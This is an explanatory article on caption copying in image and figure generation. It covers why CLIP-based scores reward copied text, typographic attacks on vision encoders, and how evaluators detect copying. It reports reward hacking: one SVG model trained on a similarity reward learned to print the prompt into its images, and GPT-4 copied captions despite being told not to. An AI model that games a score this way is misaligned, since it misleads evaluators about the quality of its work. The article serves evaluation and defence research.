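# Caption copying in image and figure generation: how similarity scores reward it, and how to detect and discourage it

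## What similarity scores measure and what caption copying is

Caption copying happens when a model that should draw what a caption describes writes some or all of the caption into the image. It occurs in text-to-image models and in language models that draw scientific figures by writing code. It matters mostly because many rankings of these models use an automatic score of how well an image matches its caption, and that score can rise when the caption's own words appear in the image.

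In a typical case from *AutomaTikZ*, Belouadi, Lauscher and Eger (2023) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 a caption that asked for a coloured picture underneath some ordinary text and included a remark on how to get the layering right. GPT-4's code draws one red triangle in the middle of the page, then prints the entire caption in very large type, including the remark about layering. The same study shows two more GPT-4 figures with copied captions, one for a diagram of vectors and transports and one for a plot of model performance. Neither caption had asked for running text.

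### From a caption to a figure

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E produce raster graphics, which are grids of pixels. These suit photographs and paintings, but a scientific figure needs exact geometry and lettering that stays legible at small sizes. In 2023, Belouadi and colleagues judged that raster generators fell short on both, so they had a language model write a program that draws the figure.

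Most of this work uses two languages, TikZ and SVG. TikZ is part of LaTeX, the typesetting system in which many scientists write their papers, and *TikZilla* (Greisinger and Eger, 2026) calls graphics languages of this kind the de facto standard in academia. SVG is a general format for vector graphics, which store shapes instead of pixels. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that SVG files are compact, easy to edit and sharp at any size, and that a language model can write them token by token like any other text. A renderer then turns the code into an image. Scores that compare image and caption use the rendered image, not the code.

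In both languages, printing a sentence is about the easiest thing a program can do. In GPT-4's code for the red triangle, one line draws the triangle and another prints the caption. Drawing a probability tree or a circuit takes many more lines.

Captions are also poor drawing instructions. Greisinger and Eger had three annotators examine 200 captions from an existing TikZ dataset. Most captions scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and many left out the type of figure, its components or its labels. One caption that GPT-4 copied mentions the influence of pre-training scale on downstream performance but gives no data points, so a model has little to work from except the caption's words.

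### Embeddings and CLIPScore

To compare a sentence with a picture, a program needs both in the same form. CLIP, a pair of neural networks from 2021, converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. One network converts images and the other converts text, and their embeddings have the same length. The networks were trained on 400 million captioned images from the web so that the embeddings of an image and its own caption point in similar directions, while those of a mismatched image and caption do not.

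The usual measure of "similar directions" is cosine similarity. For a caption embedding **c** and an image embedding **v**, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a score with one small change:

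$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0)$$

The maximum sets negative values to zero, though Hessel and colleagues never observed one. Their raw cosines ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1, which makes them easier to read without changing any ranking. The formula measures only how close the two embeddings are, whatever the reason. It does not count objects or check that an arrow points the right way.

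Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to judge which caption suits a given photograph. For literal descriptions of everyday photographs, it agreed with human ratings better than any earlier metric they tested. Figure researchers instead use it to judge images against a fixed caption, so this evidence does not automatically carry over. CLIPScore was weaker on news captions, which mostly supply context that the photograph doesn't show. It picked the caption that people preferred only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 93% for an older word-matching metric. This weakness looks relevant to figures because many scientific captions also supply such context.

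### Why values from different papers do not compare

Researchers calculate and report the "CLIPScore" in their results tables in different ways. Some drop the factor of 2.5 and multiply the cosine by 100, which gives a practical range of zero to about 40. Others report a fraction. Some replace CLIP with SigLIP, a later pair of networks that does the same job but was trained differently and produces cosines in a different range. Hessel and colleagues warned that their rescaling fits only the version of CLIP they used.

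The table shows how the same systems fare in three papers. One is *TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2023 study. CLiMA-13B is a language model that the 2023 team adapted to write TikZ, and GPT-4o is a later OpenAI model.

| System | Study | Printed CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| CLiMA-13B | Belouadi and colleagues, 2023 | 27.0 |
| CLiMA-13B | Belouadi and colleagues, 2025 | 4.0 |
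| GPT-4o | Belouadi and colleagues, 2025 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | Greisinger and Eger, 2026 | 0.147 |

A CLIPScore can be compared only with other scores from the same experiment. The sevenfold drop in CLiMA-13B's score over two years doesn't mean the model got that much worse, because the 2025 study used SigLIP and a new set of test captions. In the GPT-4o comparison, even after moving the decimal point to match scales, 0.147 becomes 14.7, less than half of 31.8. Greisinger and Eger used a different test set and long descriptions instead of captions.

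### Scores that use human-made images

If a human-made figure exists for the caption, an evaluator can measure how closely the generated image resembles that figure, without using the caption. Three of these reference-image scores appear repeatedly in the literature on figures.

- **CLIPScore between two images** is the cosine similarity of two image embeddings from CLIP. Belouadi and colleagues introduced this use in 2023, as far as they knew.
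- **DreamSim** passes each image through three networks, joins the three outputs, applies a further learned transformation and takes the cosine. One of the three is CLIP and another is a close relative, so DreamSim is not independent of CLIP.
- **DINO similarity** compares embeddings from DINO, a vision network whose training used images without captions or labels.

Kernel Inception Distance (KID) also uses embeddings. It measures how far the distribution of a model's images is from that of human-made images, so a lower score is better. KID doesn't compare images with their captions, so a model could score well by drawing convincing figures of the wrong things.

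### An invented example

Suppose the caption is "A cycle of three states, with an arrow from each state to the next". One model correctly draws three plain circles joined by three arrows. Another model prints the caption in a box. The numbers below are invented, and the embeddings have three entries, while real ones have hundreds. The caption's embedding is (1, 2, 2), with length 3, and the embedding of a human-made figure for the caption is (−2, 6, −3), with length 7.

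| Image | Embedding | Cosine with caption | CLIPScore | Cosine with human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three circles with arrows | (−3, 6, −2) | 5/21 = 0.24 | 0.60 | 48/49 = 0.98 |
| Caption in a box | (6, 3, −2) | 8/21 = 0.38 | 0.95 | 12/49 = 0.24 |

The box scores much higher on CLIPScore but much lower on the comparison between images. CLIP's image network responds to written words as well as to shapes, which is enough to produce this result. The size of the effect for real models has to be measured.

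### Copied captions and needed text

In evaluation, caption copying means visibly writing some or all of the input caption into the image where the task did not call for those words. Shared words alone are not evidence of copying, because most figures contain words and many of those words also appear in the caption. A plot of loss against training steps should have "loss" on one axis. One caption in the 2023 study asks for the expression graph of x² + 2xy + y², which can't be drawn without writing x and y.

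When Belouadi and colleagues scrambled every visible string in the human-made figures of their 2025 test set, the figures kept only 50.8% of their CLIPScore. About half of the score therefore depended on legible text, so the study treats reproducing strings as partly desirable. Penalising all text would penalise good figures. The length of the copied run is a better guide, because human authors in the 2023 study repeated single words from their captions but almost never runs of more than five words.

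The red triangle shows why the definition includes "those words". Its caption called for ordinary text on top of a picture, but any filler would have done, and the instructions about layering were plainly not meant for display. Other inputs call for exact wording, such as a request for a poster with a given slogan, or the machine-written descriptions that Greisinger and Eger used in place of captions, which spell out the labels the figure should carry. For these inputs, a high overlap between prompt and picture may be what the user wanted, so a count of shared words is hard to interpret until someone has checked whether the prompt called for those words in the picture.

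### Three routes to a copied caption

The same picture of a caption can come about through habit, selection or training, and the picture alone does not reveal which.

Belouadi and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 and Claude 2 tended to copy captions by default. Some copying persisted even after they added an instruction against it to the prompt. Nothing in the experiment rewarded either model for a high CLIPScore. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full training details, so outsiders cannot rule out some related pressure during training. The simpler explanation is that a language model given a vague caption and an easy way to print text will sometimes print the caption.

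**Selection** leaves the model unchanged and uses the score to decide what to keep. Suppose a model copies the caption in one sample out of five, and the copies always score highest. An evaluator who draws five independent samples per caption and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep a copy about 67% of the time, since the chance of no copy among five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Choosing between models by their average score has a similar effect. Selection by CLIPScore is an ordinary technique. The 2023 study used it to improve its dataset, where a model wrote five descriptions of a drawing and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. They were choosing text for a fixed image, though, so the drawings did not change.

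A developer can also use the score as a reward in training, which makes the model do more of whatever raises the score. Rodriguez and colleagues did this with a model that writes SVG from text, and found that it learned to write the exact prompt into the image. They call such behaviour reward hacking, in which the model exploits the reward function without improving its output.

Strictly speaking, only training produces reward hacking, because that is the only stage where the score acts as a reward that changes the model. A caption copied by GPT-4 in 2023 inflates reported scores just as much, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had learned to exploit the metric. Selection is harder to separate from training, because a team that trains its next model on the highest-scoring images has made the score part of training, even if its code contains no reward function.

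## Why a similarity score responds to words written in an image

CLIPScore can rise when a picture contains its caption's words because CLIP's image network learned to recognise written words. It picked up this ability while learning to match images with captions, because many images on the web have their caption's words printed in them.

### How matching captions teaches a network to read

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP's training. Each step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. N pairings are real and the other N² − N are wrong. Training adjusts both networks to raise the cosines of the real pairs and lower those of the wrong ones, which is why researchers call it contrastive. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each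 step involved more than a billion wrong pairings.

The number that training tries to lower is the loss. For image *i*, with image embeddings **v** and caption embeddings **c**, it is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{c}_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,s\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{c}_j)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of all N. A second formula does the same in the other direction, from each caption to its image, and the total loss averages the two. The scale *s* is also learned, up to a maximum of 100. At that maximum, adding 0.01 to a cosine multiplies its term by about 2.7, so even small improvements in matching can noticeably reduce the loss.

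Suppose a batch contains 20 book covers. A network that can recognise a book cover but not its title can rule out the captions about dogs and beaches, but it has to spread its probability over the 20 book captions. Its loss on each cover is log 20, or about 3. A network that also responds to the printed title can put nearly all the probability on the right caption, which brings the loss close to zero. Training therefore strengthens the network's response to letters. The same applies to shop signs, product labels and slides.

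CLIP only has to pick out which caption belongs to the image. One distinctive word from the title may be enough for that, so the network doesn't need to transcribe the title. The loss is the same whether the match came from an object or from its printed name, so this training gives the network no reason to distinguish the two.

### Early evidence from inside CLIP

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The team then studied individual neurons, the units of a network that each output a single number. OpenAI's summary, *multimodal neurons*, describes one neuron in CLIP's image network that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the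 string "$$$", and the researchers used it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

A typographic attack changes a vision model's output by placing written words in the image. Pen and paper are enough to do it. An image-generating model that copies captions into its images can have the same effect, even if no one intends an attack.

In the best-known example, someone sticks a piece of paper reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, found that their CLIP model gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. Yet when their image generator drew new pictures from the labelled apple's CLIP embedding, it mostly drew apples and never drew an iPod. The embedding therefore still contained information about the apple, even though the label had almost completely changed the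 classification. A "pizza" label had much less effect, leaving "Granny Smith" at 94%.

CLIP appears to recognise spelling in general, not only familiar words. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) made images of 20,000 real words and 20,000 random strings of letters. For each image, CLIP had to find the matching string among 20,000. It succeeded for 76% of the real words and 62% of the nonsense strings, most of which it had presumably never seen in a picture. Scientific captions are full of terms that nobody could draw, but an image containing a printed copy of such a caption can still match the original on spelling alone.

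Materzyńska and colleagues also repeatedly adjusted an image to raise its CLIP cosine with a text prompt. Some of the resulting images spelled out the prompt, including those for "peas" and "police". Nonsense prompts were more likely to produce lettering, possibly because there was nothing else to draw. Raising the cosine was enough to produce words in the image, without a language model that might have had a habit of copying.

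### Parrot captions

All of this fits the explanation from training, but that explanation holds only if web images contain their captions' words often enough to matter. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) checked this in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Many models from OpenCLIP, a project that trains and releases open versions of CLIP, were trained on LAION-2B, though OpenAI's CLIP was trained on a different collection.

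Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software over the images and found text in 54.6% of them. In a third of all the images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. They call these parrot captions. Overall, about 15% of caption words appeared in the image, or 30% when they allowed for recognition errors.

They then erased the text by filling its area from the surrounding pixels, and used OpenAI's CLIP to recompute the cosine similarity between image and caption. Erasing any part of a picture could lower the score, so for comparison they also erased areas that matched the shape of text in other images.

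| Image | Mean cosine with caption |
|---|---|
| No text in the image | 0.322 |
| Text in the image, unchanged | 0.336 |
| Words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Random areas of that kind erased | 0.334 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas of that kind erased | 0.326 |

Erasing the shared words lowered the cosine by 0.035 more than erasing random areas did, a difference of about a tenth of the cosine's value. But some images scored higher without their text, which can happen when the text is a watermark or a name on a bag.

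In another test, closer to caption copying, Lin and colleagues printed single words on plain backgrounds and compared each picture with the word it showed. With this version of CLIP, the mean cosine was 0.317, almost the same as the 0.322 for web images without text and their real captions. An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B gave 0.368 for the printed words.

To test whether the data cause this, the team trained small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of three million pairs, keeping the other settings fixed. Models trained only on images with text were the best at matching printed words but poor at recognising objects. With one network design, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, was 7.1%, compared with 22.8% after training on images without text.

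Text in the images did little harm when none of it appeared in the captions. Accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 20.4% from a random sample. When at least 30% of the caption's words were in the image, accuracy fell to 3.1%, which supports the idea that shared words give the network a shortcut. However, raising the overlap further did not make the models better at spotting text. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because the captions in those sets were shorter.

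Filtering training data with CLIP also creates a feedback loop. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter its collection, dropping pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. A filter that scores images higher for printed words tends to keep images that contain them, and the next generation of models then trains on those images.

### Misleading words in photographs

*SCAM*, which first appeared in 2025, is the largest collection of real photographs for testing typographic attacks. It contains 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026). A clock, for example, might be next to the word "taxi". The team made a clean version of each photograph by painting over the writing in the colour of the note.

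For CLIP and similar encoders, the answer was either the object's name or the written word, whichever had the higher cosine similarity to the photograph. Models that can answer questions were asked which of the two the image showed. Random guessing would get 50%, so a lower score means the model chose the written word more often than the object.

| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word | Drop in points |
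|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% | 61.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenCLIP, LAION-2B) | 98.5% | 74.7% | 23.8 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 17.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
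| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Across 99 encoders, the average drop was 26 points. When the team added the words digitally in a standard font instead, the average drop was 36 points. Generated figures contain typeset text, so the 36-point drop may be more relevant to them.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did far better than the encoders, but both are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the test provides little evidence about newer ones. The test also only involved naming an object, which is much simpler than grading a figure.

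### What makes an encoder more or less sensitive

Training data make a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 OpenCLIP models trained on different data. On photographs with misleading words, the model trained on a large unfiltered pool of web images got 88.7%, while the one trained on the part of that pool that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly got 71.2%. This is good evidence for the feedback loop, since the two models share a design and a source of images. Filtering by whether captions overlapped with ImageNet's class names gave 91.8%, so filtering in itself isn't the problem.

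The type of encoder also matters. With the same training data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and CLIP models 69.0%, so using SigLIP for the score probably reduces the problem without removing it. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches before processing it. Models with smaller patches were generally more sensitive to text, perhaps because they pick up finer detail.

Making the encoder bigger had no clear effect. In models that combine an encoder with a language model, a bigger language model often helped, as it did for LLaVA. But Google's Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters (52.0%) than with 4 billion (58.1%).

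The LLaVA models all use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% by itself. The preprint, *SCAM* (2025), presented their weakness as inherited from that encoder, but the 2026 version is more cautious. In the later version, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on their test, keeping the language model and training the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell. The encoder probably contributes to the problem, but replacing it isn't a dependable fix.

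### Attempts to repair the encoder

In an early attempt to fix this in 2022, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix that maps CLIP's embeddings into a smaller space, keeping information about objects and discarding spelling. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs with misleading written labels, but fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Lin and colleagues trained a new CLIP model on 107 million LAION images in which their software had found no text. Its mean cosine for single words on plain backgrounds was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but OpenAI had used almost four times as many images, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from leaving out text.

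Newer repairs change a finished encoder without retraining it. They work on attention heads, the parts of a vision transformer that control how much each patch contributes to the network's summary of the image. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) add words at known places in ordinary images and find the heads that depend heavily on the patches containing those words. They stop these heads from passing information from the patches to the summary. Finding the heads takes 1,280 images and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

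For ViT-H/14, a large OpenCLIP encoder, this raised accuracy on a set of 1,000 attacked photographs from 53.4% to 76.2%. The share of photographs that the encoder classified as the written word fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. The gains were much smaller when the method was applied to the encoders inside newer vision-language models. On questions about images with misleading text, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7%, and InternVL3.5-14B's hardly changed.

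In November 2026, the same group published *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more elaborate way to find the heads. On average over five OpenCLIP encoders, one version of the method raised accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs from 55.1% to 70.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 81.5% to 81.1%. Two earlier repairs reached 63.6% and 66.1% in the same comparison. Another version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images. For the largest encoder, this cut the loss on clean images from 2.9 points to 0.4.

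Ignoring text does little harm when an encoder classifies photographs, where the text is only a distraction. But figures need their labels, and an encoder that ignores text might not detect that someone had swapped the names on two axes.

Lin and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained BLIP, another image-text model, on images without text. On a test where captions often refer to writing in the picture, it found the right image 31.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% after training on a random sample. A repaired encoder might therefore give lower scores to correct labels as well as copied captions. The two 2026 papers don't show whether this happens, because they test classification and question answering, not CLIPScore on figures.

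### From a changed label to a higher score

It is tempting to read a 60-point drop on SCAM as a measure of how much a copied caption would add to CLIPScore. But the two depend on different comparisons. Let **v** be the embedding of an image without the words and **v′** its embedding with them. The label changes when

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}',\text{written word}) > \cos(\mathbf{v}',\text{object name})$$

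This compares two texts with one image, and any lead is enough, however small. The gain from copying a caption **c** compares two images with one text:

$$\text{gain} = 2.5 \times \left[\cos(\mathbf{v}',\mathbf{c}) - \cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{c})\right]$$

(This assumes that neither cosine is negative.)

A modest difference in cosine can produce a very confident wrong label. In the apple example, "iPod" was about 5,000 times as probable as "Granny Smith". If that model used the maximum scale of 100, the two cosines differed by about 0.085. In SCAM, a photograph's label could change when the wrong label's cosine was just 0.001 higher than the correct one's.

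Caption copying also differs from an attack, where the written word competes with a clearly visible object. A copied caption agrees with the text it is scored against, and there may be little else in the picture. An encoder could therefore resist misleading labels and still give a high score to a page of copied text. The model trained on the unfiltered pool of web images did well on SCAM, but a model trained on the same pool gave a mean cosine of 0.338 in Lin and colleagues' test of single words on plain backgrounds. Cosines from different encoders don't share a scale, so this doesn't show that the model rewards words more than OpenAI's CLIP does. It does suggest that a good result on SCAM doesn't guarantee that an encoder will resist caption copying.

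The erasure experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect because it measures the cosine itself. The drop of 0.035 corresponds to about 0.09 on the original CLIPScore scale, or 3.5 points in papers that multiply the cosine by 100. These were web images that had already passed a CLIP filter, and most contained much besides text, so a figure that consists mainly of its caption could gain much more. In the tests with plain backgrounds, however, scores gradually fell for very long two-word phrases, so the result for single words may not carry over to a full caption. Measuring the gain for generated figures requires changing the text in those figures and computing the score again.

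## Spotting caption copying in a table of results

Papers on figure generation usually report several scores side by side, so an evaluator can look for signs of caption copying before opening any figures. Writing the caption into an image can raise its text-image score, but it does little to make the image resemble a human-made figure. If a model leads on the text-image score but trails on scores that compare its images with human-made figures, the evaluator should check its images for copied captions.

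The problem came to light this way in *AutomaTikZ*. In a 2024 talk about the study, Belouadi and colleagues showed a chart of their results and then asked, "Why are CLAUDE 2 and GPT-4 so good on CLIPScore?" The two models had done badly on most of the other measures. All the models compared are now outdated, but the study is still a useful example because it combines automatic scores, a count of copied words and human judgments.

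### The 2023 experiment

Belouadi and colleagues collected about 120,000 TikZ drawings with captions and used them to fine-tune LLaMA, a language model from Meta. They also built CLiMA, which is LLaMA with CLIP's embedding of the caption as an extra input. They trained both models at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In another test, they gave the larger CLiMA the embedding of the human-made figure instead of the caption's, so its input included information about the figure it was supposed to produce.

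The team tested the models on 1,000 human-made figures that it had kept out of the fine-tuning data. All were newer than the start of LLaMA's original training, so LLaMA could not have memorised them. The team could not check whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 had. Each model wrote TikZ code from the captions, with further attempts if the code produced no image.

| System | CLIPScore | Similarity to human-made figure | KID (lower is better) | Code similarity |
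|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.7 | 80.2 | 0.059 | 2.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 26.9 | 81.1 | 0.053 | 3.3 |
| CLiMA-7B | 26.8 | 80.7 | 0.068 | 2.8 |
| CLiMA-13B | 27.0 | 81.0 | 0.050 | 3.4 |
| CLiMA-13B, shown the human-made figure | 27.0 | 82.3 | 0.057 | 3.5 |
| Claude 2 | 27.8 | 75.6 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | 78.6 | 0.222 | 0.2 |

The second column of scores shows the CLIPScore between two images. CrystalBLEU measures code similarity by counting short runs of code that a generated program shares with the human-written one.

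### Reading the table

The CLIPScores of the five fine-tuned systems are within 0.3 points of each other. GPT-4 scores 2.1 points higher than CLiMA-13B on CLIPScore but 2.4 points lower on similarity to the human-made figure, and its KID is more than four times as high. Claude 2 shows the same pattern, with a smaller lead on CLIPScore and a larger deficit on the other metrics.

GPT-4 also led on two measures of how reliably the code compiled. Its programs had the fewest compilation errors, 0.38 on average, possibly because they were short. It also needed the fewest attempts to produce an image, about 1.15 per caption. Neither measure helps detect copying, because a program that only prints a sentence on an empty page also compiles very reliably.

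Seeing the human-made figure raised CLiMA's similarity score by 1.2 points but its CLIPScore by only 0.03. Looking more like that figure evidently does little to raise CLIPScore in this range, so GPT-4 must have gained its 2.1 points in some other way.

An ordinary bad model does poorly on CLIPScore as well as on the other metrics. To find out which training data mattered, Belouadi and colleagues retrained CLiMA-7B without the drawings from research papers, which made up about 70% of the collection. Its similarity to human-made figures fell from 80.7 to 75.2, about as low as Claude 2's, and its KID rose to 0.229, about as high as GPT-4's. Its CLIPScore also fell, from 26.8 to 25.3. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were unusual because their CLIPScores were high while their other scores were poor.

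Small disagreements between the columns mean little. LLaMA-13B is 0.1 points ahead of CLiMA-13B on image similarity and 0.1 behind on CLIPScore. When the team retrained CLiMA-7B without drawings from a question-and-answer site for LaTeX users, CLIPScore rose by 0.2 points and image similarity fell by 0.2. GPT-4's lead on CLIPScore is more than ten times as large as any of these differences.

GPT-4's CLIPScore also looks high compared with those of human-made figures. In the team's full dataset, human-made figures with captions of at least 30 tokens averaged about 27.1. Those with shorter captions averaged 29.1 after the team added machine-written descriptions chosen for their high CLIPScore. GPT-4 scored about as well as this second group. When a model's drawings are visibly cruder than human-made ones but its CLIPScore is similar, that is a reason to open the files and check for copied captions.

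### Counting copied runs of words

Belouadi and colleagues did open them, and found captions printed in the images. To measure how common this was, they counted n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to ten, they calculated

$$\text{copied share}_n = \frac{\text{caption } n\text{-grams that appear verbatim in the code}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the caption}}$$

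They removed comments from the code first, since comments never appear in the image.

The invented caption from earlier, "A cycle of three states, with an arrow from each state to the next", has 14 words and therefore 9 runs of six words. A program that prints the whole caption scores 100% at every run length. A program that labels its circles "state" and one of its arrows "next" copies 2 of the 14 single words, or 14%, but none of the two-word runs.

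As a baseline, the team applied the same count to the human-made figures, which almost never repeated more than five caption words in a row. LLaMA-13B and CLiMA-13B were similar, copying about 6.5% of single words and almost no sequences longer than five words. GPT-4 and Claude 2 copied more than 10% of single words and also copied sequences of every length up to ten words, GPT-4 more than Claude 2.

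The difference in single words is weak evidence of copying, since a model could reach 10% by labelling its figures more fully. The long runs are much stronger evidence, because nobody labels an axis with eight consecutive words from the caption.

The shape of the curve also indicates how long the copied pieces are. If a model printed the complete caption in 3% of its figures and copied nothing else, the copied share would be about 3% at every length. Shorter copied pieces make the curve slope down, because a six-word piece contains no seven-word run. GPT-4's curve was nearly straight, which suggests a mixture of complete captions and shorter pieces.

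These rates also limit how much of GPT-4's lead could come from copying complete captions. Suppose 10% of its figures contained the whole caption, which is roughly the most that a single-word rate just over 10% would allow. Each of those figures would have to gain 21 points to raise the average by 2.1. Starting from CLiMA's average of 27, they would have to score 48, well above the practical maximum of about 40. Complete captions therefore can't account for the whole lead. Shorter copied phrases and labels that belonged in the figures could each have added a little to many scores, and some of GPT-4's drawings may have matched their captions better.

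### Code is only a proxy for visible text

The count searches the program's code, so it can include words that don't appear in the picture. For example, the caption of the red triangle contains "overlay" and "picture". CLiMA-13B did not print this caption, but its code contains both words because they are also the names of TikZ options. Colour names cause the same problem. The count can also include text that the program draws in white or places outside the page.

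The count can just as easily understate or miss copying. If a model puts one word of the caption in bold, the formatting command interrupts the run, and a ten-word copy may be counted as two shorter ones. Splitting the caption over several boxes has a similar effect, and paraphrases aren't counted at all. The count also doesn't reflect type size, although a caption in huge type probably affects an image's embedding more than one in small type.

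Most false matches involve one or two words, so they hardly affect the result for long runs. For images without code, an evaluator has to use OCR, which reads the text in the picture.

### Copying despite an instruction

All of this copying happened despite an instruction against it. Belouadi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for a step-by-step drawing guide, then the full code and finally a summary. Their prompt also included a sentence that began "Avoid any direct inclusion of the caption or any lengthy text sequences".

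Without the instruction, someone could argue that a caption belongs with a figure and that GPT-4 was being helpful by including it. The n-gram counts were also measured with the instruction in place, so the rates without it were probably higher. The study doesn't report those rates, so it is impossible to tell how much the instruction helped.

### What the annotators preferred

If caption copying inflates CLIPScore but not human ratings, people should rank GPT-4 lower than CLIPScore does. Belouadi and colleagues tested this with best-worst scaling, in which annotators see several images and pick the best and the worst. An image's score is the share of annotators who picked it as best minus the share who picked it as worst, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

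The team used 100 items from the test set and asked two separate questions, with four expert annotators for each.

- **Caption similarity.** Which image fits the caption best, and which fits it worst? The choices were figures by CLiMA-13B, LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 and the human author.
- **Reference similarity.** Which image looks most like the human-made figure, and which least? Here the CLiMA that had seen the human-made figure took the human author's place.

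To check agreement, the team repeatedly split the annotations into random halves and correlated the two halves' scores. The correlation was moderate, at 0.60 for caption similarity and 0.58 for reference similarity. In a trial, paid crowdworkers' answers had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the experts' answers, so the team left the crowdworkers out.

On caption similarity, GPT-4 dropped from first place among the three models to last when the team ranked them by mode, the most common score. CLiMA-13B came first, with a mode above zero, followed by LLaMA-13B. By average score, GPT-4 was still slightly ahead of both.

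To see how this can happen, suppose one model scores −0.5 on six figures and 1 on four, while another scores 0.25 on six and −0.5 on four. The first has the lower mode but the higher average, 0.1 against −0.05. GPT-4 seems to have been like the first model, often poor and sometimes clearly the best. The mode is a reasonable guide for someone who will draw one figure and use it. But CLIPScore is reported as an average, and on average the annotators also put GPT-4 first. The evidence that people saw through the copying is therefore weaker than GPT-4's fall in rank suggests.

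Belouadi and colleagues suspected that copied text had swayed the annotators too. In 75% of the cases where GPT-4's figure was rated best, it contained more n-grams from the caption than the figure rated worst. This may be a slight bias towards images of text, as the team concluded. But GPT-4 copied more than the other models in general, so its figure would often contain more caption n-grams whichever figure the annotators preferred. Interpreting the 75% would require the same percentage for the cases where GPT-4's figure was not rated best. The n-grams also include single words, so some of the matches may be correct labels, which are a good reason to prefer a figure.

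GPT-4 had the lowest mode and average for reference similarity, though its average was only slightly lower. Its figures looked least like the human-made ones according to both people and the image score.

### Two correlations that are too close to call

The team therefore concluded that similarity to a human-made image is probably the more robust score for figures that contain text. They supported this by using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings, to correlate each automatic score with the matching human judgment.

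| Comparison | Single figures | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore and human caption similarity | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| CLIPScore between images and human reference similarity | 0.25 | 0.8 |

For single figures, the two scores' correlations with human judgments differ by 0.02. Each correlation is based on at most 400 figures, from 100 items and four systems, so sampling error alone is about 0.05 on each. Both scores predicted human judgments of individual figures about equally poorly.

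The gap between 0.5 and 0.8 looks more impressive, but it comes from a tiny number of systems. For *n* systems without ties, where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks, the coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two neighbours swap places, the sum of *d*² is 2, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 with four systems and 1 − 12/24 = 0.5 with three. Four systems without ties cannot produce 0.5, and the team's table of automatic scores has no row for human authors, so the caption comparison probably covered just the three models. In that case, each score put one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, and 0.5 and 0.8 differ only because the number of systems differs.

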